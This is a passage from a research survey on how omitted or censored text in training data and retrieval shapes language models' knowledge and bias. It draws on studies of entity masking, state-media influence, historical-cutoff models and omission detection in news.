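In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) examined whether removing knowledge also damages a model's ability to read and reason. They used software to replace the names of people, places and other entities throughout the corpus with labels such as PERSON184. The software caught roughly 87% of the names. They then compared models trained on the altered text with matched models trained on the original.

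The models trained on labels lost almost all ability to answer factual questions from memory. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, these models did as well as the ordinary ones or better, so they had lost facts rather than the ability to use them. The method itself causes some of the memory loss, because the software also replaces names in the questions, and no model can determine where PERSON184 was born without further information.

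### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model may be able to infer a fact even after every statement of it has been removed from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance between "City 50337" and other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. None gave the city's real name. After training, the model could often identify the city as Paris, and name its country and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

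Other experiments had models infer whether a coin was biased from individual flips, or identify a mathematical function from examples of its output. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted, but the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions. The model also already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to that knowledge.

In a later study, *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The symbol still appeared in answers such as 10. None of the models, including two with about a billion parameters, learned to solve problems with zero. They did better when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, perhaps because the digits on either side provided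 more information.

A few examples changed the result. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, a model that had first trained on ordinary English got more than 60% of the zero problems right. With 1,024, it got more than 90%. But the models trained on each problem about 160 times, so 64 examples had far more effect than 64 mentions would in a corpus that a model trains on once. These results therefore don't necessarily show that a filter has to catch nearly every mention of a fact to keep a model from learning it.

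In the ten-trial example, a model might infer that some results are missing if its training data still includes a remark that "most of the trials disappointed." Four favorable reports and one unfavorable one, without that remark, would give it no such clue. Inference may protect a model when facts are removed carelessly, but probably less well when the remaining data is consistent.

### Influence functions

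Retraining a model to test each suspect document would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. For a training document z and a test sentence q, the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a piece of text, and ∇L is the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would alter that loss. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, and helps determine how far they would shift if z counted slightly less in training. A high score means the model should predict q less well without z. If q is "Paris is the capital of France", a document that teaches this fact should score highly.

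The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations against retraining. They trained small models with and without sentences that supported chosen facts, and kept the facts that only the model trained on the full corpus got right. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both things in the fact on a Wikipedia corpus, and at most 35% did on a corpus of openly licensed text. The methods were better at finding examples of some grammatical patterns, scoring up to 86% on one pattern.

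Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. On Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten named only one of the two things in the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues found that such documents help a model learn a fact, so it isn't necessarily wrong for the method to rank a sentence highly when it doesn't state the full fact.

The retraining results that served as the standard were also uncertain. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the 3,221 Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts. The model trained without those sentences got 261 facts wrong that the other model got right, so it also got roughly 158 right that the other got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to reduced competition between answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for instance, a model may be less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.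 But they trained only one model per condition, so some of the changes in both directions may be noise, and a control model trained with random sentences removed would show how many.

A more basic limitation of influence functions for detecting omissions is that they only rank documents in the training data. Suppose an investigator uses them to find out why a model describes the drug as effective. They may correctly identify the four genuine, favorable reports, but not the five unfavorable ones missing from the data. An investigator who already had one of the missing reports could use the formula to estimate the effect of adding it.

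### Removing one side of a question

Most of these experiments remove isolated facts and count how many a model can still identify. They provide strong evidence that missing text causes missing knowledge, but much less information about whether removing one side of the evidence gives a model a false belief.

The pronoun experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Language models tend to interpret a sentence more accurately when the pronoun fits the stereotype for a profession, such as "he" for a developer. The researchers identified professions for which OLMo 2 showed this bias and swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. After they retrained both models on a short stretch of the altered text, the bias shrank in each, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

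This shows that changing the balance of the training text for even a small part of training can change a model's bias. Swapping a pronoun should have a stronger effect than deleting a document, though, because it adds a counterexample as well as removing an example. Suppose nine documents call a developer "he" and one says "she". Deleting six of the nine leaves a ratio of "he" to "she" of 3:1, while swapping the pronoun in six produces 3:7. The bias was also in how a model interprets a sentence rather than in its factual knowledge.

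Krestnikov's arithmetic experiment also did not delete facts. Models trained on censored corpora are closer to real cases of omission, but those corpora differ from ordinary ones in many other ways.

A more direct experiment could use the drug example. Researchers would invent 200 drugs, so that no other text could supply the missing facts, and write ten trial reports for each. They would then prepare four versions of the evidence.

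| Version | Favorable reports | Unfavorable reports | Favorable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| One-sided removal | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Opposite removal | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Balanced removal | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The last three versions each omit five reports, so they differ only in balance. Each remaining report would appear in the same number of paraphrases, because models often fail to learn a fact from a single mention.

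One corpus could contain 50 drugs in each version, because testing each version on a separate model would be wasteful. Over four training runs, the researchers would rotate the versions so that every drug appeared once in each. This would give 200 results per version, with a sampling error of at most 3.5 percentage points on any percentage. Repeating the four runs with new random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs.

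The tests would have to measure belief as well as recall. The researchers could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "most trials of this drug succeeded" and "most trials of this drug failed", using the log-likelihood difference from *Layer of Truth*. They could also ask the model whether the drug works, score each side of its answer separately, and have it advise a hospital on whether to stock the drug.

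If a model follows the surviving text, it should favor "succeeded" after one-sided removal and "failed" after balanced removal, even though both remove five reports. If it becomes less certain by the same amount in both cases, the removal has left it less informed without biasing it. A second round could add a register entry for half the drugs, stating that ten trials took place but giving no results. This would test whether evidence of missing trials makes a model more cautious.

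Invented drugs would keep outside knowledge from affecting the results, but they would also make the model unusually dependent on the reports. With a real drug, the model could also draw on what it knows about similar treatments, so removing reports might change its belief less.

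## Comparing models trained on censored, state-controlled and historical text

Researchers can study the effects of omission by comparing models trained on existing texts that differ in what a government allowed, or in what anyone could have known at the time. Only a few companies can retrain a leading model to see how a government's censorship affected it, and even they can't recover articles that censorship discouraged people from writing. Comparisons of existing texts cover omission on a far larger scale than experiments that remove chosen facts. But the texts also differ in authors, subjects, size and style, any of which could explain why the models differ.

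### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia most readers in mainland China use. The Chinese government has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, and did so intermittently before that. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and lets pages on sensitive subjects cite only government media. It has no page for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the site returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create one.

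They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For a word t, they computed

s(t) = (average cosine similarity of t to positive words) − (average cosine similarity of t to negative words).

They did this with two lists, each containing positive and negative words. The first followed the themes of Communist Party propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity as positive and words for chaos and decline as negative. The second came from a general dictionary of favorable and unfavorable words. The table gives the difference in s between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favorable than Wikipedia.

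| Category | Propaganda themes | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Historical events involving the Party | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and others the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Democracy had less favorable associations in Baidu Baike on both lists, and the Party had much more favorable ones. Freedom was closer to words such as "chaos" on one list but no different on the general list. Historical events such as the Cultural Revolution had slightly more favorable associations, though the result was statistically clear only on the general list.

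On the general word list, dissidents' names had more favorable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, the opposite of what Yang and Roberts expected. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people to form strong associations. Wikipedia had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 names, although Baidu Baike was 16 times larger. Near-total removal may therefore leave a model with weak associations for a person rather than ones that match the government's view. However, the same names were much closer to the negative words on the propaganda list, which fits this explanation less well.

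Yang and Roberts also tested whether these differences affect a practical task. They trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same 5,000 labeled headlines but embeddings from different encyclopedias, and tested them on more than 12,000 headlines about the sensitive subjects. The programs with Baidu Baike embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about figures the Party praises more positively. Ratings of headlines about historical events showed no consistent difference. The effect for freedom was about a third as large in the most accurate type of program as in the simplest. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with Baidu Baike (82.8% against 81.6% for the most accurate type), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the censored source.

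### How much do authors and topics explain?

Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship. Mainland Chinese writers might describe the Party more favorably than writers in Taiwan or overseas even if nobody reviewed their work. The embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way as Baidu Baike's did. Censorship could explain this similarity, but so could the writers' own views, since mainland authors also write the newspaper. All ten categories were also politically sensitive, so the results can't show whether Baidu Baike is more positive or negative in general.

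Matching articles on the same subjects would remove differences in topic. Adjusting for authorship is harder to justify. Censorship affects who becomes an editor and what those editors know, so comparing only similar authors would remove part of the effect being measured. Censorship has also affected Wikipedia, which makes it an imperfect comparison. Yang and Roberts cite evidence that an earlier block reduced contributions even from people outside China, who had lost much of their audience.

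*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compares answers to prompts in the Simplified characters of mainland China and the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have identical words and grammar in both scripts, so translation can't explain a difference in the answers. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. When asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention, surveillance and forced indoctrination. The first answer could pass a claim-by-claim check even though it omits these abuses.

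Ahmed and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1,147 sensitive subjects, ten times each. They also asked about 491 random nouns as a control, since cultural differences or a shortage of text in one script should affect ordinary nouns too. They then classified the answers with a program trained to tell Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. When the prompts were in Chinese, the program classified significantly more of the Simplified answers as resembling censored text for four of the seven models, but not for GPT-4o Mini or either Claude model. The program may partly detect an encyclopedia's style, but it also correctly sorted 91% of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*.

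The results for refusals are harder to interpret. Six models refused at significantly different rates in the two scripts on sensitive subjects, and only one did on the ordinary nouns. But the models refused more often overall in Traditional characters (9,835 times, against 7,850 in Simplified), although training on censored text would seem more likely to increase refusals in Simplified. Models also rarely have reason to refuse on ordinary nouns, so the nouns are a weak control for this measure.

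### Tracing state media into commercial models

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies to link state media to the answers of commercial models. They began with about 730,000 Chinese articles. Most were newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long sequences of words with the state articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. An audit that identifies state media by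 web address, as WorldStateMedia does, would therefore miss most of the copies.

The second study looked for signs of the same text in commercial models. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether its output closely matched the rest. The GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. The models had therefore almost certainly trained on such text, though the rates don't show how much of it.

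For the third study, the researchers continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They used three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 144 political questions with the original model's answers. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets had smaller effects in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

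The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know each answer's original language, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favorable than its English ones 75.3% of the time. For other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a model judged the answers, the figure was higher for larger models: 88% for Claude Opus against 69% for Claude Sonnet, and 84% for GPT-4o against 73% for GPT-3.5. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

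The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Where the press was less free, models described the country's government and leaders more favorably in its own language than in English. Models gave similar answers in both languages for the countries with the freest press, or were slightly more critical in the local one. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it was specific to questions about the country itself. The finding is a correlation across 37 countries, and those with little press freedom also differ from the rest in wealth, history and how much text they put online.

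Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state media on training data best explains all six. Their evidence is persuasive that commercial models have absorbed state media and that such text can change a model's answers. It is weaker on how much state media contributes to the difference between languages. The studies also measured favorability rather than missing facts. An answer can be more favorable because it praises the government, because it leaves out a massacre, or both.

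### Flooding and censorship

Governments that control the media publish their own account and suppress others. Waight and colleagues discuss both practices, but their training experiment added state text without removing critical text, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

Deleting critical text and flooding a corpus with favorable text can produce the same balance. Suppose a corpus has 100 articles that praise a government and 100 that criticize it. Deleting 50 critical articles leaves a ratio of 2:1, and so does adding 100 favorable ones. A model that follows the balance of its training text would shift equally in both cases. But deletion may remove some facts from the corpus entirely, while flooding keeps all 100 critical articles, so a knowledge probe might still find facts that the model rarely outputs unprompted.

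Pan and colleagues' document counts suggest that deleting text about the rarer account harms completeness more than adding text about the common one. Lower counts for the rarer account were associated with a much larger drop in complete answers than higher counts for the common account. These correlations mostly concern disputed dates and numbers, so they may not hold for politics.

One comparison in the training experiment helps separate the effect of what state articles say from the effect of what censors remove. The unscripted news also came from state-controlled outlets and presumably left out much of the same criticism, so the larger effect of scripted news probably comes from what those articles say. A more direct test would train four models: one on an unaltered corpus, one with state articles added, one with critical articles deleted, and one with both changes. If the second and third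 corpora had the same ratio of favorable to critical text, a consistent difference between those two models would show that deletion has an effect of its own.

### Models with a historical cutoff

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, so they know where the omission starts. They can then ask about earlier events to see how much the model learned from the text it had, and about later events to check whether newer text leaked in.

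Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They measured how much descriptions of 2,344 historical events surprised it, using

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where p(text) is the probability the model assigns to the description. TypewriterLM's surprise rose around 1913 and stayed higher for later events. Llama 3.1, which trained on modern text, showed no such rise.

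Luo and colleagues then asked several historical models to explain 1,744 of the events. The strict score requires the right year and correct information that is not already in the question. The relaxed score does not require the year.

| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events, strict / relaxed | Later events, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
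| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score, explaining no later events, means very little because it could explain almost nothing from its own period either. A fairer measure divides the share of later events a model explains by the share it explains from its own period. If models recall leaked events as easily as others, the relaxed scores imply that TypewriterLM's training data included text about roughly 3% of later events, and Talkie's about 1.7%. The true shares could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall. They could also be lower, because a model may sometimes guess the details from the question.

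Later text isn't easy to remove from a historical corpus, even when dates are known. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library catalog that dated every volume of a periodical by the year the series began. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though they filtered its corpus for anachronisms.

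Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on recent web text. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have understood or answered roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from the mix of subjects in old books and from errors in software that converts scanned pages to text. In a separate test, models trained on software-converted text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Conversion errors can therefore make a model appear to lack facts that its source texts contain.

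### A gap in the Chinese court records

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, built a model of classical Chinese from books written before 1840. Most of the books had no dates, so Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained little written after 1644 apart from scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Liu then had a language model re-date the books from their titles and opening lines, and searched the new corpus for later text using signs that the cleaning rules hadn't used. At least four whole books still appeared to be too recent, and one medical classic contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

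Liu tested the finished model on histories compiled after 1840 that narrate events year by year, measuring its surprise relative to a modern model's. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern models, the ratio was about 1.00.

Liu then came close to a controlled experiment by training smaller models on corpora with known differences. Adding some later books and court records increased the text by only 2.7% but lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The models with and without the additions were within 2% of each other in every decade up to the 1810s, and diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. One version of the larger corpus had accidentally lost the records for 1821–1861, which provided another check. Events from the 1820s to the 1850s were 5–10% more surprising to the model trained on that version than to one that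 had the records. In every other decade the two models were within about 3% of each other.

A gap in the middle of a corpus can therefore leave a measurable trace in a model. But finding it required a reference set, in this case a separate history that covers the missing years. The kind of question also matters. The added records made no difference when Liu tested knowledge of people's courtesy names, because court records rarely give them. None of the tests revealed the later material still in the main corpus. Surprise also depends on style. It was 17% higher on the events after 1840 for a model trained on books up to 1644 than for the model trained up to 1840, although neither corpus was meant to cover those years.

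### Beliefs formed without later facts

A model that lacks later facts may answer confidently using what it knows. Liu asked both versions of the Chinese model to complete a sentence beginning "The fire-wheel carriage is", a nineteenth-century term for a train. The version with leaked text answered that it is "what is now called a train". The cleaned version explained that the carriage gets its name from having "the force of fire". That explanation is sensible for someone who has never heard of a train, but it gives the reader no sign that a fact is missing.

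Historical models also reproduce beliefs that later writers challenged. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and warns that they produce antisemitic statements. Their sources contained such statements, so omission is not the only cause. The models also lack the following century of criticism and evidence, which a modern model's training data would include. These models alone cannot show how much that later text would have changed their answers.

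A date cutoff removes documents based on when they were written, while selective removal depends on what they say. A cutoff therefore removes both praise and criticism written after the date, but it can still distort the balance between them if the evidence changed over time. If the first five of the ten drug trials produced four successes and one failure, a cutoff after the fifth would leave the same record as deleting five failures.

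Users can, however, allow for a known cutoff date more easily than for censorship. Someone who knows that a model's training text ends in 1913 can disregard the lack of information about 1914 in its answers. A censor deletes events from a period that the training text otherwise covers well, so the absence of a protest from the model's answers looks like evidence that no protest happened. But selective removal may leave more clues than a cutoff does, such as a passing reference to the missing event, from which a model could infer part of it.

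Historical corpora also have selection problems. Harvard's library supplied almost 98% of the text for TypewriterLM, and Liu excluded 825 books that couldn't be dated. Kocur's cleaning program dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, which removed about half of all the digits in the text. Tables and price lists were affected most, so if a model can't give grain prices from 1880, the cause might be this filtering rather than the cutoff.

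### Do models discount censored sources?

A careful reader who knows that a newspaper may not report failures treats the absence of such reports as weak evidence that there were none. In the drug example, the odds of success among the surviving reports are 4:1. A reader who knew that selection had multiplied the odds by six could divide by six to recover the original 4:6.

No published study appears to show a language model correcting for known censorship in this way. Commercial models have surely been trained on a great deal of text about censorship in China, yet Waight and colleagues found that they describe its government more favorably in Chinese. This suggests that any correction is incomplete, though the models might have been even more favorable without it.

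*Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with examples that agreed with one source more often than the other. The models learned to follow the more reliable source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) proposes a way training could produce this preference. This work is related to detecting omissions, but both papers consider the reliability of what a source states, not what it leaves out.

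Models also have trouble ignoring sources that a prompt describes as unreliable. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model fully kept an untrustworthy source out of its summaries, despite instructions to ignore it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with advice from a predictor of stated accuracy r. With four options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the advice should multiply the odds of the recommended answer against any other by

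r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy this equals 1, so the advice should have no effect, and at 0% the advice should rule out the recommended answer. Both models still moved toward that answer in both cases.

Correcting for censorship is harder than either task, because the model has to estimate what the missing reports contained. Researchers could test this by training a model on the five surviving drug reports and a statement that the manufacturer had suppressed five of six failures. A model that corrected for the censorship would lower its estimate of the success rate from 80% (four of five) to 40% (four of ten). If the model repeated the statement when asked but still recommended the drug because of the four successes, it would have learned about the censorship without correcting for it.

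## Correcting omissions in an answer

A model that never learned about five of the drug's ten trials can still describe them if someone supplies the reports when it answers. This repair leaves the model unchanged, so outsiders can use it on commercial models, but they have to repeat it for every question. It has five steps:

1. Gather independent sources, such as a trial register as well as journal articles.
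2. List the relevant facts that the sources contain and the draft answer doesn't.
3. Decide which of those facts would change a reader's conclusion.
4. Revise the draft to include them.
5. Score the new answer against the same reference set.

The metrics that list missing facts can do the second step. They are safer than asking a model whether anything is missing, since the models tested on AbsenceBench often overlooked deletions. A second attempt also needs new information. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which models that retried reasoning problems without outside feedback kept their errors or made new ones. Asking "Did you leave anything out?" may get a model to add facts it knows, but it can't supply any the model never learned.

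### Revising the ten-trial answer

Suppose the draft describes four favorable trials and one unfavorable one. One revision adds five true but minor favorable details, such as that patients in trial 2 found the tablets easy to swallow. A second adds the five failed trials that the draft left out. A third adds only the sentence "Six of the ten registered trials failed."

| Answer | Claims | Precision | Favorable trials covered | Unfavorable trials covered | Success rate a reader would infer |
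|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 1/6 | 80% |
| Five minor details added | 10 | 10/10 | 4/4 | 1/6 | 80% |
| Five missing trials added | 10 | 10/10 | 4/4 | 6/6 | 40% |
| Summary sentence added | 6 | 6/6 | 4/4 | 1/6 | 40% |

Adding the minor details doubles the answer's length without supplying any of the missing evidence. Adding the missing trials takes the same number of claims and halves the apparent success rate. The summary sentence corrects the impression with a single claim, but a grader that checks for individual trials would give it no credit because it doesn't identify the ones that failed. The reference set should therefore include the overall result as well as each trial.

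### Misleading news previews

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested detection and revision on news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media before they open an article. They call a preview misleading if the full article would substantially change a reader's view of what happened, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was, but not if the article only adds detail. The preview for one article about a failed military coup showed Turkish soldiers standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square, which suggested routine security.

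GPT-4.1 labeled each preview by writing one interpretation from the preview alone and another from the article, then comparing the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the same previews independently, and the researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed, more than 84% of the total. The resulting benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 1,000 reserved for testing. Human annotators agreed with 94% of the test labels. Dropping the disputed cases makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test previews easier to judge than those in a real news feed.

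The researchers also trained OMGuard, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, to compare the two interpretations and explain what the preview left out. They then had models rewrite misleading headlines by adding at most three words.

| Model | Misleading previews detected | Headlines corrected, with the omission explained | Headlines corrected, with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 42% | 88% | 27% |
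| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 95% | 75% |

Identifying the omission was harder than rewriting the headline. When the researchers told a model that a preview was misleading but not why, its success rate fell to 17%. OMGuard improved at correction even though its training included no rewriting. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the previews that were not misleading, compared with 4% for the largest Qwen model.

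The correction rates apply only to 265 previews that GPT-5 had already corrected both with free rewriting and with minimal edits. Across all 500 misleading test previews, GPT-5 corrected 78% with free rewriting and 54% with minimal edits, so the other models would probably do worse on the full set too.

Missing background or conditions explained 323 of the 500 misleading previews, so adding a few words was often enough to correct them. To see whether a corrected headline also matched the article's emphasis, the researchers identified three frames (broad angles such as economics, crime or public opinion) in each preview and three in its article. Misleading previews shared about 56% of their frames with the article. Rewriting increased the overlap but didn't make it complete. A headline can stop giving a false impression and still present only one of an article's angles, because three extra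 words leave little room for the others.

The photograph also stayed the same. Free rewriting corrected 88% of previews in which the headline was the main problem but only 46% of those in which the photograph was. In a small trial on 20 previews that rewriting couldn't fix, replacing the photograph with a generated image raised the success rate to 90%. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that editors choose more representative photographs from their archives rather than publish generated images.

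### Finding missing context in related texts

A news preview can be checked against its full article, but most answers and posts don't come with one. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OmiGraph, which looks for a post's missing context in other news from the preceding days. It selects the most similar articles and splits them and the post into sentences. A language model then judges whether the post omits something in the articles and suggests a motive, such as playing down the politics behind an action. A neural network combines the sentences and suggested motives to classify the post as real news or misinformation.

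Adding OmiGraph to BERT, an older language model, raised its F1 score from 0.71 to 0.75 on English posts and from 0.79 to 0.84 on Chinese ones. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complex issues, so an omission alone is not a sign of deception. When no related articles were available, Wang and colleagues had a model guess the missing context, and the English score was still 0.73–0.74. Such guesses may help flag a suspicious post, but they need to be checked before anyone adds them to an answer.

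OmiGraph records why something may be missing, while *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) has a model write out the missing fact. Llama 3.1 8B compares each sentence in a post with each of three related articles, then writes a short phrase stating something the article includes and the sentence doesn't, or reports that nothing is missing. In one example, a post describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. The related articles add that only two officers were on duty and that protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

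This method scored an F1 of 0.79 in English and 0.89 in Chinese, 2.6 and 2.8 points (hundredths) above the best OmiGraph results. Removing the related articles lowered the English score by 4.4 points. Keeping the articles but replacing the written facts with plain links lowered it by 3.0, so stating the missing facts helped beyond retrieval alone. The exact gain over OmiGraph is uncertain because the researchers copied OmiGraph's scores from its paper instead of rerunning it. The researchers' own English results are also inconsistent, since they report an accuracy of 80.8% but their F1 scores imply about 78.7%.

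Both experiments tested only whether the suggested omissions helped classify posts, not whether they were correct or important. The English posts averaged fewer than two sentences, so almost any article would contain facts that the posts lacked. Still, a written fact is more useful for revising an answer than a suspicion of bias, because an editor can check the fact and add it.

### Recognizing omission without outside evidence

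*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) tested how well models can explain why a message is misleading, without giving them a related text. The benchmark contains 2,216 messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated. One message uses accurate figures to compare poverty under two US presidents but gives too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programs. Five models received each message with a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. They had to identify how the message misled, how emotional it was and what its author intended. The table gives F1 scores for four of the labels.

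| Model | Intent to distort | Highly emotional | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Same label for every message | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Every model scored lower on omission than on intent or emotion, but part of that difference comes from how common the labels are. About 63% of the messages were labeled for intent to distort and only 16% for omission. A program that labeled every message as an attempt to distort would score 0.78 on intent, as the last row shows. GPT-5.6 Sol helped prepare the reference labels, which may have raised its scores.

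Fabrication is a fairer comparison because it was slightly rarer than omission, but four of the five models identified it more accurately. The models were much better at predicting what a reader would conclude from a message, and 84–97% of their predictions fully matched the reference. A model can therefore predict the impression a message gives without being able to identify the missing fact that would correct it.

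### When retrieval brings back the same gap

Retrieval can supply a missing fact only if the searched collection contains it. If journals published four favorable trials and one unfavorable one, a more thorough search of those journals will find the same 4:1 ratio. A hundred websites that summarize the journals add no independent evidence. A trial register can fill the gap if companies had to list their trials before they knew the results. Similarly, in the state media experiment, articles from every claimant made answers more consistent.

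A search may select documents from only one side even when the collection contains both. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate but one-sided documents to a searchable collection and asked 210 questions on controversial subjects. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's average score when the added documents made up about 19% of the documents arguing for or against each topic.

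| What the model received | Added documents in favor | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two in favor, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| The balanced set, with the same instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Changing the documents helped much more than telling the model to be fair, since an instruction can't supply missing arguments. Choosing documents that differed in content was less reliable. It selected fewer of the added documents than the balanced method did, but the average was still −0.15 when those documents argued against the proposition. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) explains that differently worded passages may support the same viewpoint. It also found viewpoints that this kind of selection had missed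 in the same search results.

Balancing also helped when nobody had added one-sided documents. The average rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with almost no change in accuracy. But the method depends on finding documents from both sides, so it can't correct for a collection that is missing one side.

### One-sided answers from search systems

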